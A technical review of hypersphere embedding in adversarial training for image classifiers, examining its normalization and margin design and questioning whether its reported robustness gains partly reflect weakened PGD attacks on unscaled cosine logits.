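Feature normalization divides $z$ by its length. All classes share the factor $\|z\|$, so removing it never changes which class scores highest, but it changes the probabilities and therefore the gradients that both the attacker and the trainer follow.

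Weight normalization divides each $W_l$ by its length, which can change the predicted class. Suppose two weight vectors are 90 degrees apart and one is twice as long as the other. The longer vector's class then covers 63 of the 90 degrees between them. After normalization, each class covers 45.

After both steps, the logits are the cosines themselves. These lie between −1 and 1, too narrow a range for softmax to give confident probabilities, so training multiplies them by a scale $s$. It also subtracts a margin $m$ from the cosine of the true class. The complete loss is

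$$\mathcal L^{m}_{\mathrm{HE}}(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}.$$

Pang and colleagues use $s=15$ and a margin of $m=0.2$ on CIFAR-10. During training, the margin reduces a cosine of 0.6 between an image and its true class to 0.4, so the loss is low only if all the other cosines are well below 0.4. At test time there is no margin, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest cosine.

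### A loss from face recognition

All these parts come from face recognition, where systems usually compare two photographs by the cosine between their features. Softmax cross-entropy trains dot products instead, so researchers looked for losses that train the cosine directly.

In *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) fixed the length of the features after noticing that clear frontal photographs produced long features and blurred or turned faces produced short ones. In a test set sorted by feature length, comparisons between two photographs with short features were by far the least reliable. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017), whose subtitle includes the phrase "deep hypersphere embedding", normalized the weights but not the features and multiplied the true class's angle by a whole number. *NormFace* (2017) then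 trained softmax on cosines.

*CosFace* (Wang, Wang et al., 2018) and *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu et al., 2018) both presented the formula with the subtracted margin in January 2018. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo et al., 2018) moved the margin inside the cosine.

| Loss | Normalized | True-class logit in training |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | Weights | $\lVert z\rVert\cos(m\theta_y)$, extended so that it always falls as the angle grows |
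| NormFace | Features and weights | $s\cos\theta_y$ |
| CosFace, additive margin softmax | Features and weights | $s(\cos\theta_y-m)$ |
| ArcFace | Features and weights | $s\cos(\theta_y+m)$ |
| Hypersphere embedding | Features and weights | $s(\cos\theta_y-m)$ |

Pang and colleagues call their margin angular, but they subtract it from the cosine, as in CosFace. One of their NeurIPS reviewers could not see how HE differed from CosFace. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) also describes HE as CosFace applied directly to existing adversarial training. HE is the same as CosFace as a loss, but Pang and colleagues also use it inside the attack and argue why it fits with adversarial training.

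The CosFace paper also explains why a margin needs normalized features. Early in training, $\cos\theta_y-m$ is often smaller than the cosine of some wrong class. If the feature length could vary, the network could then lower the loss by shrinking the feature toward zero without improving any angle.

### In the attack and in the weight update

Adversarial training computes one loss to generate the attack and another to update the model, and HE changes both. In PGD-AT with HE, the attack takes ten steps of 2/255 to increase the cross-entropy of the softmax of the ten cosines, without a margin. Training then minimizes $\mathcal L^{m}_{\mathrm{HE}}$ on the attacked images by updating the feature extractor and the class directions.

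For TRADES, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L^{m}_{\mathrm{HE}}(x,y)+\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x^*)\big),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the softmax of the cosines. The margin applies only to the clean image and its label. The penalty for changed predictions has none, and neither does the attack, which maximizes that penalty. The extra work amounts to a few vector normalizations per image, which is negligible next to a pass through the network.

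An early version of the paper multiplied the cosines by $s$ everywhere. In the published formulas, $s$ appears only together with the margin, so the attack uses unscaled cosines. This difference matters for the paper's main argument about the attack.

### Learned directions instead of fixed centers

MMC keeps the class centers constant, whereas HE fixes only the length of the class weights and learns their directions during training. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, can therefore be closer together than cats and trucks, which is impossible with the standard max-Mahalanobis centers because they are equally far apart. HE also removes the limit on the number of classes, since any number of directions fits into a feature space if their spacing can vary.

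In return, HE gives up the guarantee that every pair of classes is well separated. The CosFace paper argues that the best solution for softmax spreads the directions evenly over the sphere, but the loss has no term that measures their spacing. Fakorede and colleagues add one. For each class they take the largest cosine with any other class direction, and they penalize the average:

$$\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max_{j\ne i}\frac{W_i^\top W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}.$$

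Only the max-Mahalanobis arrangement reaches the smallest possible value, $-1/(L-1)$, so the penalty pushes the learned directions toward the arrangement that MMC imposes. The penalty raised accuracy by about one point under PGD with 500 steps, but by only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, which is less than the variation between training runs.

HE also keeps softmax cross-entropy, but it bounds the logits. Any two logits can differ by at most $2s$, which is 30 on CIFAR-10. In MMC, differences of about 222 made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. HE therefore avoids this simplest form of gradient masking, although small logits can also interfere with an attack.

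### Do attacks waste steps on feature length?

The first argument for combining HE with adversarial training concerns the attack. Grouped by wrong class, the cross-entropy gradient at the attacked image $x'$ is

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\sum_{l\ne y}p_l\,\nabla_{x'}\big[(W_y-W_l)^\top z'\big].$$

Pang and colleagues assume that one wrong class $j$ has a much higher probability than all the others and drop the rest of the sum. With $\varphi$ for the angle between the feature $z'$ and the vector $W_y-W_j$, the attack then lowers $\|z'\|\cos\varphi$. By the product rule,

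$$\nabla_{x'}\big(\|z'\|\cos\varphi\big)=\cos\varphi\,\nabla_{x'}\|z'\|+\|z'\|\,\nabla_{x'}\cos\varphi.$$

Class $j$ overtakes the true class when $\cos\varphi$ drops below zero, whatever the length of the feature. The left-hand term only shortens the feature, so Pang and colleagues regard it as wasted effort. Feature normalization removes it. To a first approximation, a step of size $\alpha$ satisfies

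$$\cos\varphi^{t+1}\;\ge\;\cos\varphi^{t}-\alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{x}\cos\varphi^{t}\big\|_1,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The normalized attack achieves equality, the fastest possible decrease. They conclude that it crosses the boundary in fewer steps.

This conclusion does not follow, because the inequality compares single steps from the same point, not whole attacks. In the simplest case, the attacker moves the feature directly, in steps of length 1. If the feature has length 10 and $\varphi=45°$, the unnormalized attack goes straight to the boundary, which is 7.07 away. The normalized attack moves at right angles to the feature and has to travel at least 7.85, the length of a circular arc. Its first step turns the feature further, by 5.7 degrees compared with 4.4. But the unnormalized attack also shortens the feature, which makes it easier to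 turn, and its last steps turn it by about 8 degrees each. Shortening the feature is therefore not pure waste. A real attack works on pixels, through a nonlinear network, so this example shows that the claim needs an experiment, not that normalization hurts.

The assumption of one dominant wrong class is reasonable for ordinary networks, whose logits have no upper limit, but it can fail when the logits are bounded cosines. Suppose that the ten class directions are evenly spaced and that the attack has moved the feature to the boundary between the true class and one rival. The feature's cosine is 0.67 with both of these classes and −0.17 with each of the other eight. With $s=15$, the rival's probability is about 270,000 times that of any other wrong class, so the approximation is excellent. With unscaled cosines, as in the published attack, the ratio is only 2.3, and the rival accounts for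 just 22% of the sum.

At the start of an attack, the approximation can fail even with a large scale. A feature that points exactly along its own class direction has the same cosine with all nine wrong classes, so none of them dominates. With $s=15$, one wrong class's cosine must exceed those of the other wrong classes by about 0.3 before that class has 90% of the weight.

When the assumption fails, normalization still keeps the attack from spending effort on length, but the equality for $\cos\varphi$ no longer holds. The gradient then averages over many other classes and mostly pushes the feature away from its own class, not toward the nearest boundary. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Pang and colleagues raised a related concern about testing, that smaller logits could inflate HE's accuracy under PGD.

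### The evidence on attack steps

A reviewer also objected that the submitted paper never confirmed the claim about more effective perturbations. The published version contains a direct test. Pang and colleagues took a wide residual network that they had trained in the ordinary way, without HE, and attacked it with and without feature normalization in the attack's loss:

| Attack | Accuracy without normalization (%) | Accuracy with normalization (%) |
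|---|---|---|
| PGD, one step | 67.09 | 62.89 |
| PGD, two steps | 50.37 | 33.75 |

Both columns show the same network, so the difference between them comes from the attack alone. The difference is large at two steps, which shows that normalization can make the attack's first steps more effective.

The reason is less clear. Normalizing the features removes the length term but also shrinks the logits, and smaller logits alone can make PGD effective again against an overconfident network, as in Croce and Hein's tests. A third column, with all the logits divided by a constant, would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also uses attacks of at most two steps, where an early advantage matters most. Longer attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero even without normalization, so normalization could only reduce the number of steps needed.

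An attack that needs fewer steps is useful in training because each step takes time. Pang and colleagues ran PGD-AT with attacks of one to seven steps and tested the resulting networks with PGD-20. Three-step training with HE gave 53.22% accuracy, slightly more than the 52.67% of seven-step training without it, and used roughly half the computation.

But these networks also differ in the loss used for the weight update. If HE improves accuracy under PGD-20 in some other way, a three-step network with HE can overtake a seven-step network without it even if HE doesn't make the attacks more efficient. Isolating the effect on the attack would require normalizing the features only in the attack's loss and leaving the weight update unchanged.

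### Easy and hard examples

Feature length also appears in the weight update. With $\varphi_l$ for the angle between $z$ and $W_y-W_l$, gradient descent changes the feature extractor's parameters $\omega$ in the direction

$$\sum_{l\ne y}p_l\,\|W_y-W_l\|\,\big(\cos\varphi_l\,\nabla_\omega\|z\|+\|z\|\,\nabla_\omega\cos\varphi_l\big).$$

If an image is already on the right side of every boundary, the network can reduce the loss by making the feature longer. Consider two classes whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1. For an easy image with $\cos\varphi=0.5$, doubling the feature length from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.079 to 0.007 without changing the angle. For a misclassified image with $\cos\varphi=-0.1$, the same doubling raises the loss from 0.97 to 1.31, and the network can correct the classification only by changing the angle.

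Pang and colleagues argue that much of ordinary training goes into lengthening the features of easy images. Normalization prevents this by fixing their length. Because the cosine has a maximum, there is soon little left to improve on easy images, and the hard images dominate the update. In adversarial training, these are typically the images that the attack has changed most successfully.

Ranjan and colleagues had made the same argument about blurred faces. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism more exactly in their paper on additive margins. Passing a gradient back through the normalization divides it by $\|z\|$, so a feature half as long receives twice the gradient. They compare this to selecting hard examples for training, and they warn that the gradient can become extremely large for very short features.

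Their results suggest that this emphasis can reduce accuracy on better photographs. With a margin of 0.4, normalizing the features raised the identification rate on MegaFace, a face collection with many poor photographs, from 70.96% to 72.44%, but lowered it from 87.31% to 84.51% on the better photographs of another collection. They recommend feature normalization mainly for low-quality images. Attacked images may be similar to low-quality ones, but this is only an analogy.

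One reviewer doubted that bounding the cosines solves the problem, since larger values still contribute more. The objection only partly holds, because cross-entropy multiplies each contribution by the wrong class's probability $p_l$, which is small for easy images. But this factor also weakens the original argument, because even without normalization, a confidently classified image has a tiny $p_l$ and hardly affects the update. Another reviewer asked why more attention to hard examples should always help, given that some images may be too hard to learn robustly. The derivation does not address this question.

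After 70 epochs of PGD-AT, Pang and colleagues measured the ratio of the loss gradient's size on an attacked image to its size on the clean original, for several layers of a network. The ratio was higher with HE, so HE did give attacked images more weight relative to clean ones.

This fits the argument but tests it only indirectly. PGD-AT never trains on clean images, so their gradients don't affect the update. The division of weight between easily resisted attacks and successful ones does matter, but the ratio does not measure it. The ratio could also rise just because the gradients on clean images shrink. The comparison is more relevant for TRADES, which trains on both the clean and adversarial versions of each image.

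### Class weights of equal length

The argument for weight normalization is about balance between classes. In a batch of images, gradient descent moves the weight vector of class $l$ in the direction

$$\sum_{k:\,y_k=l}z_k-\sum_k p_l(x_k)\,z_k.$$

The left-hand sum runs over the images of class $l$ and the right-hand sum over all images in the batch. The vector tends to grow longer if its class has more images or longer features, and a longer vector leaves less space for its neighbors.

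CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but adversarial attacks reintroduce an imbalance. An untargeted attack on a dog image usually makes the classifier predict "cat" and hardly ever "airplane", so some pairs of classes are confused far more often than others. Pang and colleagues add that a successful attack gives the true class a low probability, so the image's feature enters the update of that class's weight vector, $W_y$, almost in full. That feature points toward the wrong class, so it pulls $W_y$ that way too. As the attacks change from batch to batch, the weight vectors oscillate in both length and direction.

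Normalization stops the swings in length but not in direction. Pang and colleagues report no measurements of how much the weights of an ordinary adversarially trained network differ in length or how far they oscillate, so this argument has the least direct support.

In the ablation tests, feature normalization alone added about half a point of accuracy under PGD-20, weight normalization alone added nothing, and the two together added about five points. The arguments about attack steps and hard examples assume feature normalization without weight normalization, so they predict a clear gain from feature normalization alone. But a clear gain appeared only with both normalizations, which make the logits pure cosines. This could mean that the two normalizations reinforce each other in training, or that bounded logits affect the PGD test itself.

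### What the margin adds

With normalized vectors, a margin in the cosine is also a gap between angles. Take two class directions that are an angle $\gamma$ apart. Without a margin, the boundary lies halfway between them. The margin moves the point at which the training loss treats the two classes as tied toward the true class by an angle $\delta$, where

$$\sin\delta=\frac{m}{2\sin(\gamma/2)}.$$

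For ten evenly spaced classes, $\gamma$ is 96.4 degrees. With $m=0.2$, $\delta$ is 7.7 degrees, so the feature has to be within 40.5 degrees of its class direction instead of 48.2. The same requirement applies to the other class, which leaves a gap of about 15 degrees between the two.

If the two directions are only 60 degrees apart, $\delta$ grows to 11.5 degrees. The cosine margin therefore requires a wider gap between classes that the network represents as similar, which are also the classes that attacks confuse most. SphereFace's gap instead shrinks in proportion to $\gamma$, which Wang and colleagues criticize in the CosFace paper. ArcFace keeps the gap the same for all pairs, which Deng and colleagues consider geometrically cleaner, and it did slightly better than CosFace in their tests.

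The margin $m$ cannot exceed $L/(L-1)$ for $L$ classes, which is 1.11 for ten classes. If a feature lies exactly on its class direction and the directions are evenly spaced, its cosine is 1 with its own class and $-1/(L-1)$ with the others, and the limit is the difference between these. In practice the limit is much lower. On face data, accuracy stopped improving at $m=0.35$, and networks with margins above 0.45 failed to train.

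Pang and colleagues do not derive a link between the margin and robustness. They cite earlier work in which large margins helped, and report that a suitable margin added about two points to TRADES. Unlike MM-LDA, PGD-AT computes its loss on the features of attacked images, so keeping those features 7.7 degrees clear of the boundary gives some information about the effect of pixel changes, not only about distances in feature space. The link is looser in TRADES, where the margin applies to clean images and only the penalty term ties the attacked images to them.

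### Angles in place of cosines

Pang and colleagues also propose a modified version, m-HE, which replaces each cosine in the softmax with the negative angle:

$$p_l\propto e^{\cos\theta_l}\quad\text{becomes}\quad p_l\propto e^{-\theta_l}.$$

The reason lies in the derivative of the cosine,

$$\nabla_\omega\cos\varphi=-\sin\varphi\,\nabla_\omega\varphi.$$

The factor $\sin\varphi$ is largest at 90 degrees, on the boundary between two classes. It falls again for strong adversarial examples, whose features the attack has pushed far to the wrong side. HE therefore gives these examples less weight than borderline ones, which conflicts with the aim of concentrating on hard examples. Adversarial training also uses each attacked image only once, so it cannot make up for the low weight later. The derivative of the angle itself does not contain $\sin\varphi$.

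The concern is valid for HE as Pang and colleagues configure it, but the effect is moderate. With ten evenly spaced classes, a feature that the attack has moved all the way onto the wrong class's direction has $\varphi=138°$, so $\sin\varphi$ is 0.67. The weight of an example also depends on the wrong class's probability, which is almost 1 for this feature. On the boundary, it is 0.95 with $s=15$ and $m=0.2$, because the margin already puts the true class at a disadvantage. The completely fooled image therefore has about 30% less weight than the borderline one. Without the margin, the probability on the boundary would be one half, and the fooled image would have more weight than the borderline one.

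Using angles also makes the margin angular, with the same width for all pairs of classes. Wang and colleagues had considered an angular margin for face recognition and judged it better in principle, but they chose a cosine margin because it takes less computation.

Under the PGD-20 attack, m-HE did about half a point better than HE when combined with PGD-AT, but slightly worse when combined with TRADES or adversarial logit pairing. Pang and colleagues observe that m-HE helps only methods that train exclusively on adversarial examples, but they do not explain why. The reviewer who had doubted the bounded cosines thought m-HE did not fit the paper's idea and suggested moving it to the appendix.

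## How much robustness did hypersphere embedding add in its authors' tests?

On CIFAR-10, a network trained by PGD-AT kept 53.97% accuracy under PGD-20, and adding HE to the training raised this to 59.36%. That is a large gain for a change that hardly affects clean accuracy or training time. But about three quarters of the gain disappeared when Pang and colleagues attacked the HE network with its own training loss.

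### Gains by attack

In their main experiment, Pang and colleagues added HE to PGD-AT, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, and trained each method without HE as a control. They used WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, and trained it for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images, cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 75 and 90. They limited training perturbations to 8/255 and gave HE its usual scale of $s=15$ and margin of $m=0.2$. The test attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.031 and took smaller steps of 0.003.

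The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when HE is added:

| Test | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| One gradient step | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| PGD-20 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| PGD-500 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| PGD with momentum, 20 steps | +5.1 | +5.6 |
| DeepFool | +4.3 | −0.2 |
| FAB | +3.2 | −0.1 |
| Feature attack | +0.5 | +3.0 |

The one-step attack and the three versions of PGD maximize cross-entropy, and HE adds four to six points under each. DeepFool and FAB search for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary, and the feature attack works on the network's features instead of its probabilities. The gain varies much more under these three attacks. For TRADES, it disappears under both boundary attacks. For PGD-AT, most of it remains under the boundary attacks, but it nearly disappears under the feature attack.

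Adding hypersphere embedding (HE) to adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy by 5.4 points under PGD-20 but only 1.7 under PGD-500. The additional steps lowered the HE network's accuracy by 5.9 points and its control's by 2.2, so 20 steps were too few to measure the HE network's robustness.

A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so one NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper compared only the lowest accuracies and found that HE added about one percentage point for each of the three training methods. Another reviewer asked for accuracy under all the attacks together, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. AutoAttack scores networks this way. This test is stricter because two attacks that leave the same accuracy may cause errors on different images.

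Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on too little variety in the attacks, since most papers used only PGD or weaker versions of it. Pang and colleagues used more attacks than that, but several shared one loss, so a weakness in that loss would affect all of those.

The Carlini–Wagner attack could have exposed such a weakness, since it uses the difference between two logits. However, the version tested was far too weak to compare the two networks. It left the PGD-AT network at 84.00% accuracy without HE and 84.07% with it, whereas PGD-20 reduced the network without HE to 53.97%.

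### Faster training and ImageNet

HE also improved the results of two cheaper forms of adversarial training. Fast adversarial training attacks each batch with a single step, and free adversarial training is the method of Shafahi and colleagues that reuses gradients. The modified version, m-HE, replaces cosines with angles. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
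|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 83.80 | 46.40 | 11.38 |
| Fast with HE | 82.58 | 52.55 | 11.48 |
| Fast with m-HE | 83.14 | 53.49 | 11.49 |
| Free | 77.21 | 46.14 | 15.78 |
| Free with HE | 76.85 | 50.98 | 15.87 |
| Free with m-HE | 77.59 | 51.85 | 15.91 |

Here m-HE did about one point better than HE. With PGD-AT, m-HE was half a point better under PGD-20 but two points worse under DeepFool (59.47% versus 61.56%), so its advantage also depends on the attack.

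The largest gains came on ImageNet, where Pang and colleagues used free adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255 and a scale of $s=10$. For ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 31.39% to 39.85%, and clean accuracy rose from 60.28% to 61.83%. Three larger networks gained between 6.7 and 8.1 points under the same attack. These robustness gains were measured only with PGD, and the reviewer who compared the lowest accuracies asked for stronger attacks.

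### Attacking with HE's own loss

Pang and colleagues made one direct check for gradient masking. Their usual PGD attack maximized cross-entropy on the network's output. The adaptive version instead maximized the training loss $\mathcal L^{m}_{\mathrm{HE}}$, including its scale and margin. The accuracies of the two PGD-AT networks, in percent, were:

| Network and attack loss | 20 steps | 500 steps |
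|---|---|---|
| With HE, usual loss | 59.36 | 57.59 |
| With HE, training loss | 55.25 | 52.54 |
| Without HE, usual loss | 53.97 | 51.63 |

The gain shrinks from 5.4 to 1.3 points at 20 steps and from 6.0 to 0.9 points at 500 steps. The figures for the network without HE need no such correction because the usual attack loss is already its training loss.

A 20-step attack using the training loss fooled the classifier on more images than a 500-step attack using the usual loss. Running an attack for longer is a common way to check that it is strong enough, but here that check would not have revealed the weakness of the attack with the usual loss. Its extra steps, from 20 to 500, lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the attack appeared to have nearly converged.

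The adaptive loss differs from the usual one in two ways, and a short calculation shows which of them matters. For an attacked image $x'$, the gradient of the loss with scale $s$ and margin $m$ is

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L=s\sum_{l\ne y}p_l\,\nabla_{x'}\big(\cos\theta_l-\cos\theta_y\big),\qquad p_l=\frac{e^{s\cos\theta_l}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}}.$$

The margin appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every wrong class, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the margin does not affect its steps. The scale does affect them, because it determines how the weight is divided among the wrong classes.

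Assuming the two attacks were otherwise alike, the four-point drop must therefore come from the scale. The early and published versions of the paper differ on whether the usual attack included the scale, and the drop settles this. If the usual attack had included $s=15$, both attacks would have taken the same steps and left nearly the same accuracy. So the 59.36% was measured under an attack on unscaled cosines, or at least on cosines with a different scale.

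### How a small scale misdirects the attack

The effect is easiest to calculate for ten evenly spaced class directions. A feature that points exactly along its own class direction has a cosine of 1 with that class and $-1/9$ with each of the other nine. Its true-class probability is

$$p_y=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+9e^{-s/9}}.$$

For $s=1$ this is only 0.25, although no feature could be better placed. For $s=15$ it is 0.9999995.

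The next table shows how two quantities change as the feature turns toward the nearest wrong class: the true-class probability, and that wrong class's share of the total gradient weight on all wrong classes. The values are calculated for the ideal arrangement, not measured on a trained network.

| Position of the feature | Probability, $s=1$ | Rival's share, $s=1$ | Probability, $s=15$ | Rival's share, $s=15$ |
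|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its class direction | 0.25 | 11% | 0.9999995 | 11% |
| Halfway to the boundary | 0.23 | 16% | 0.9999 | 99% |
| On the boundary | 0.18 | 22% | 0.50 | over 99.9% |

With $s=15$, the attack concentrates on the rival class soon after the feature starts to move. With $s=1$, its weight is spread over all nine wrong classes throughout, and 78% is still on classes that are far behind when the feature reaches the boundary.

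Evenly spaced class directions sum to zero, so the feature's ten cosines with them do too, and the nine wrong ones average $-\cos\theta_y/9$. If every wrong class has the same weight, the attack therefore only lowers $\cos\theta_y$, pushing the feature away from its own class in whatever direction the pixels allow. The nearest boundary is 48 degrees from the class direction, but a feature that moves at right angles to all the other class directions can turn by 90 degrees before its label changes.

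The small scale weakens the attack but doesn't disable it. Moving away from the right class often leads into a wrong one, and the rival class still has somewhat more weight than the other wrong classes. PGD-20 on unscaled cosines reduced the HE network's accuracy from 86.19% to 59.36%.

The problem could be worse on ImageNet. With 1,000 evenly spaced classes and $s=1$, a perfectly placed feature gets a true-class probability of 0.3%. When a feature is on the boundary between the true class and a rival, the rival gets about 0.2% of the weight on the wrong classes. With $s=10$, the value used in training, its share is still only about 54%. The cross-entropy attack may therefore be poorly aimed at either scale, so it is more important to check the 8.5-point gain for ResNet-50 with another loss than to check the CIFAR-10 gains.

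A targeted attack largely avoids the difficulty because it raises the probability of one chosen class, which moves the feature toward that class even if all the others have equal weight. However, it needs a separate attempt for each target. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, by Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), describes the same trade-off in AutoAttack, where the untargeted APGD variants are fast but less effective than the targeted ones, which take more computation. They propose an untargeted variant that starts with cross-entropy and then changes its loss. It is nearly as effective as the targeted attack and takes little computation.

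The small scale may also affect HE's training. In the published formulas, the training attack uses unscaled cosines too, so the network trains on perturbations that are less effective than they could be. Using $s=15$ in the training attack might make HE more robust. It would also reduce the difference between the usual and adaptive test results, because the network would have trained against the stronger attack.

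### Other evidence that logit scale distorts tests

Researchers knew before HE that very large logits can stop PGD, and later work has shown that PGD's result can change over a wide range of logit scales. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a TRADES-trained network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The accuracy under PGD changed considerably, although none of these factors changes a predicted label.

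To fix this, Xu and colleagues run PGD on the cosines between the feature and the class weights, which don't change when the logits are rescaled. They prove that the gradient of this loss cannot vanish through overconfidence, because cosines are bounded. But a gradient can be well above zero and still point in a poor direction, as it does for HE with $s=1$. They also multiply the cosines in the attack by a scale $s$, which they describe as improving numerical stability. With more than two classes, this scale also affects how much weight the attack gives each wrong class, so the attack still depends on its own scale even though it doesn't depend on the target network's.

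The clearest experiment on small and large logits comes from language models. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then divided its logits by a constant, the temperature, to make it extremely underconfident or overconfident. All three versions give the same answers, so their true robustness is identical. Their measured accuracies, in percent, were:

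| Test | Original | Underconfident | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked reviews | 88.96 | 88.96 | 88.96 |
| BAE (changes words) | 31.39 | 31.21 | 37.71 |
| TextFooler (changes words) | 17.82 | 20.98 | 54.35 |
| PWWS (changes words) | 20.42 | 25.17 | 59.29 |
| DeepWordBug (changes characters) | 20.11 | 32.18 | 65.60 |

Underconfidence produced a false gain of up to 12 points, but none under one attack. Overconfidence had a much larger effect. Raina and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature before the attack removed most of the false gains, and they recommend this step for every robustness test. The adaptive attack on HE makes the same kind of correction by restoring the scale the network had in training.

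The cause is slightly different, though. With HE, the gradient is easily large enough for PGD, but it points in a poor direction. The film reviews have only two classes, so the attack has only one wrong class to push toward, and no temperature can make it divide its effort badly. The underconfident model instead gave its chosen class a probability of about 50.00007% on average, which left the attack almost no change to observe.

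Other defenses that reduce the logits, such as label smoothing and logit squeezing, have raised similar doubts. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, note that critics have attributed these methods' apparent robustness to gradient obfuscation. They list HE separately, as a variant of adversarial training. That describes the training method fairly, but HE's standard PGD test also ran on very small logits.

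### Tests without the network's gradient

Pang and colleagues also attacked the networks without using their weights, with SPSA and a similar method, NES. Both attacks used the difference between the true class's logit and the largest wrong-class logit as the loss instead of cross-entropy, so the choice of scale should hardly matter. Under 80 steps of SPSA, HE raised PGD-AT's accuracy from 65.67% to 65.97%. It also raised TRADES's accuracy by 0.3 points, but lowered logit pairing's by 1.3 points. Under 80 steps of NES, HE changed accuracy by less than one point for all three.

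These small gains agree with the adaptive test but are weaker evidence. Each gradient estimate used only 128 random samples, as in the group's first, weak SPSA tests of MMC. Accuracy was also still falling between steps 50 and 80, by 2.8 to 4.4 points under SPSA and by 1.5 to 2.6 points under NES. An attack that fools so few of the vulnerable images could fail to reveal a real difference between two networks.

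A third method, ZOO, estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. Against it, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy by 1.2 points for PGD-AT, 2.2 for logit pairing and 2.7 for TRADES. But accuracy stayed above 71% in every case, so this attack was even weaker.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Pang and colleagues made theirs on the control networks, which lacked HE. HE improved accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.8 to 2.6 points, excluding cases where a control network was tested on examples made from its own weights. The logit scale of the network under test cannot affect these attacks. But the comparison may favor HE, because examples made on networks without HE may transfer better to other networks without HE. A balanced test would also use examples made on networks with HE.

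Pang and colleagues concluded from these results that HE improves robustness reliably and does not merely obfuscate gradients. They are right to the extent that HE did not fail the way MMC without adversarial training did, when its accuracy fell to zero under the right attack. White-box PGD also remained far more effective than the black-box attacks against the HE networks, as expected when gradients are not obfuscated. But HE could improve robustness and still owe part of its measured gain to a weaker attack.

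They also tested the networks on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. There were 15 kinds at five levels of severity. No attacker is involved, so a misleading gradient can't affect the results, which are average accuracies in percent:

| Images and training | Without HE | With HE | Change | Change on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 77.23 | 77.29 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
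| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 77.73 | 80.55 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 75.36 | 75.78 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet, free training | 28.22 | 30.04 | +1.8 | +1.6 |

The improvements are close to the changes in clean accuracy, so they mostly reflect a better classifier overall rather than specific resistance to corruption. On ImageNet, hypersphere embedding helped with blur and weather effects but reduced accuracy on all three kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise, for example, accuracy fell from 29.21% to 27.63%.

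### Which part of HE produced the gain?

To find out which ingredient mattered, Pang and colleagues added the parts of HE separately. They did this with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and with free adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Added to training | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | ImageNet, PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.97 | 31.39 |
| Weight normalization | 53.93 | 31.68 |
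| Feature normalization | 54.46 | 38.92 |
| Both normalizations | 58.95 | 39.20 |
| Both and the margin | 59.36 | 39.85 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises substantially only when both the features and the class weights are normalized. A weaker attack could produce the same pattern, because the logits in the attack are certain to stay between −1 and 1 only when both lengths are fixed. If only one is fixed, the other can still grow and make the logits large.

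The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well, since feature normalization alone accounted for 7.5 of the 8.5 points. This fits better with the original argument that normalized features make adversarial training more effective. Alternatively, the ImageNet network's weight vectors may have stayed short, which would have kept the logits small during the attack even without weight normalization. Repeating each row with a properly scaled attack would distinguish these explanations.

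Pang and colleagues varied the scale and margin as well, using TRADES on CIFAR-10. Without HE, TRADES had 84.62% clean accuracy and 56.48% accuracy under PGD-20. With HE and a fixed scale of $s=15$, the accuracies in percent were:

| Margin $m$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.53 | 85.00 | 84.88 | 82.99 | 78.05 | 74.71 |
| PGD-20 | 60.35 | 61.13 | 62.02 | 61.54 | 58.05 | 56.27 |

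With a fixed margin of $m=0.2$, they were:

| Scale $s$ | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.34 | 85.70 | 85.30 | 84.88 | 77.67 |
| PGD-20 | 50.33 | 58.75 | 60.17 | 62.02 | 57.51 |

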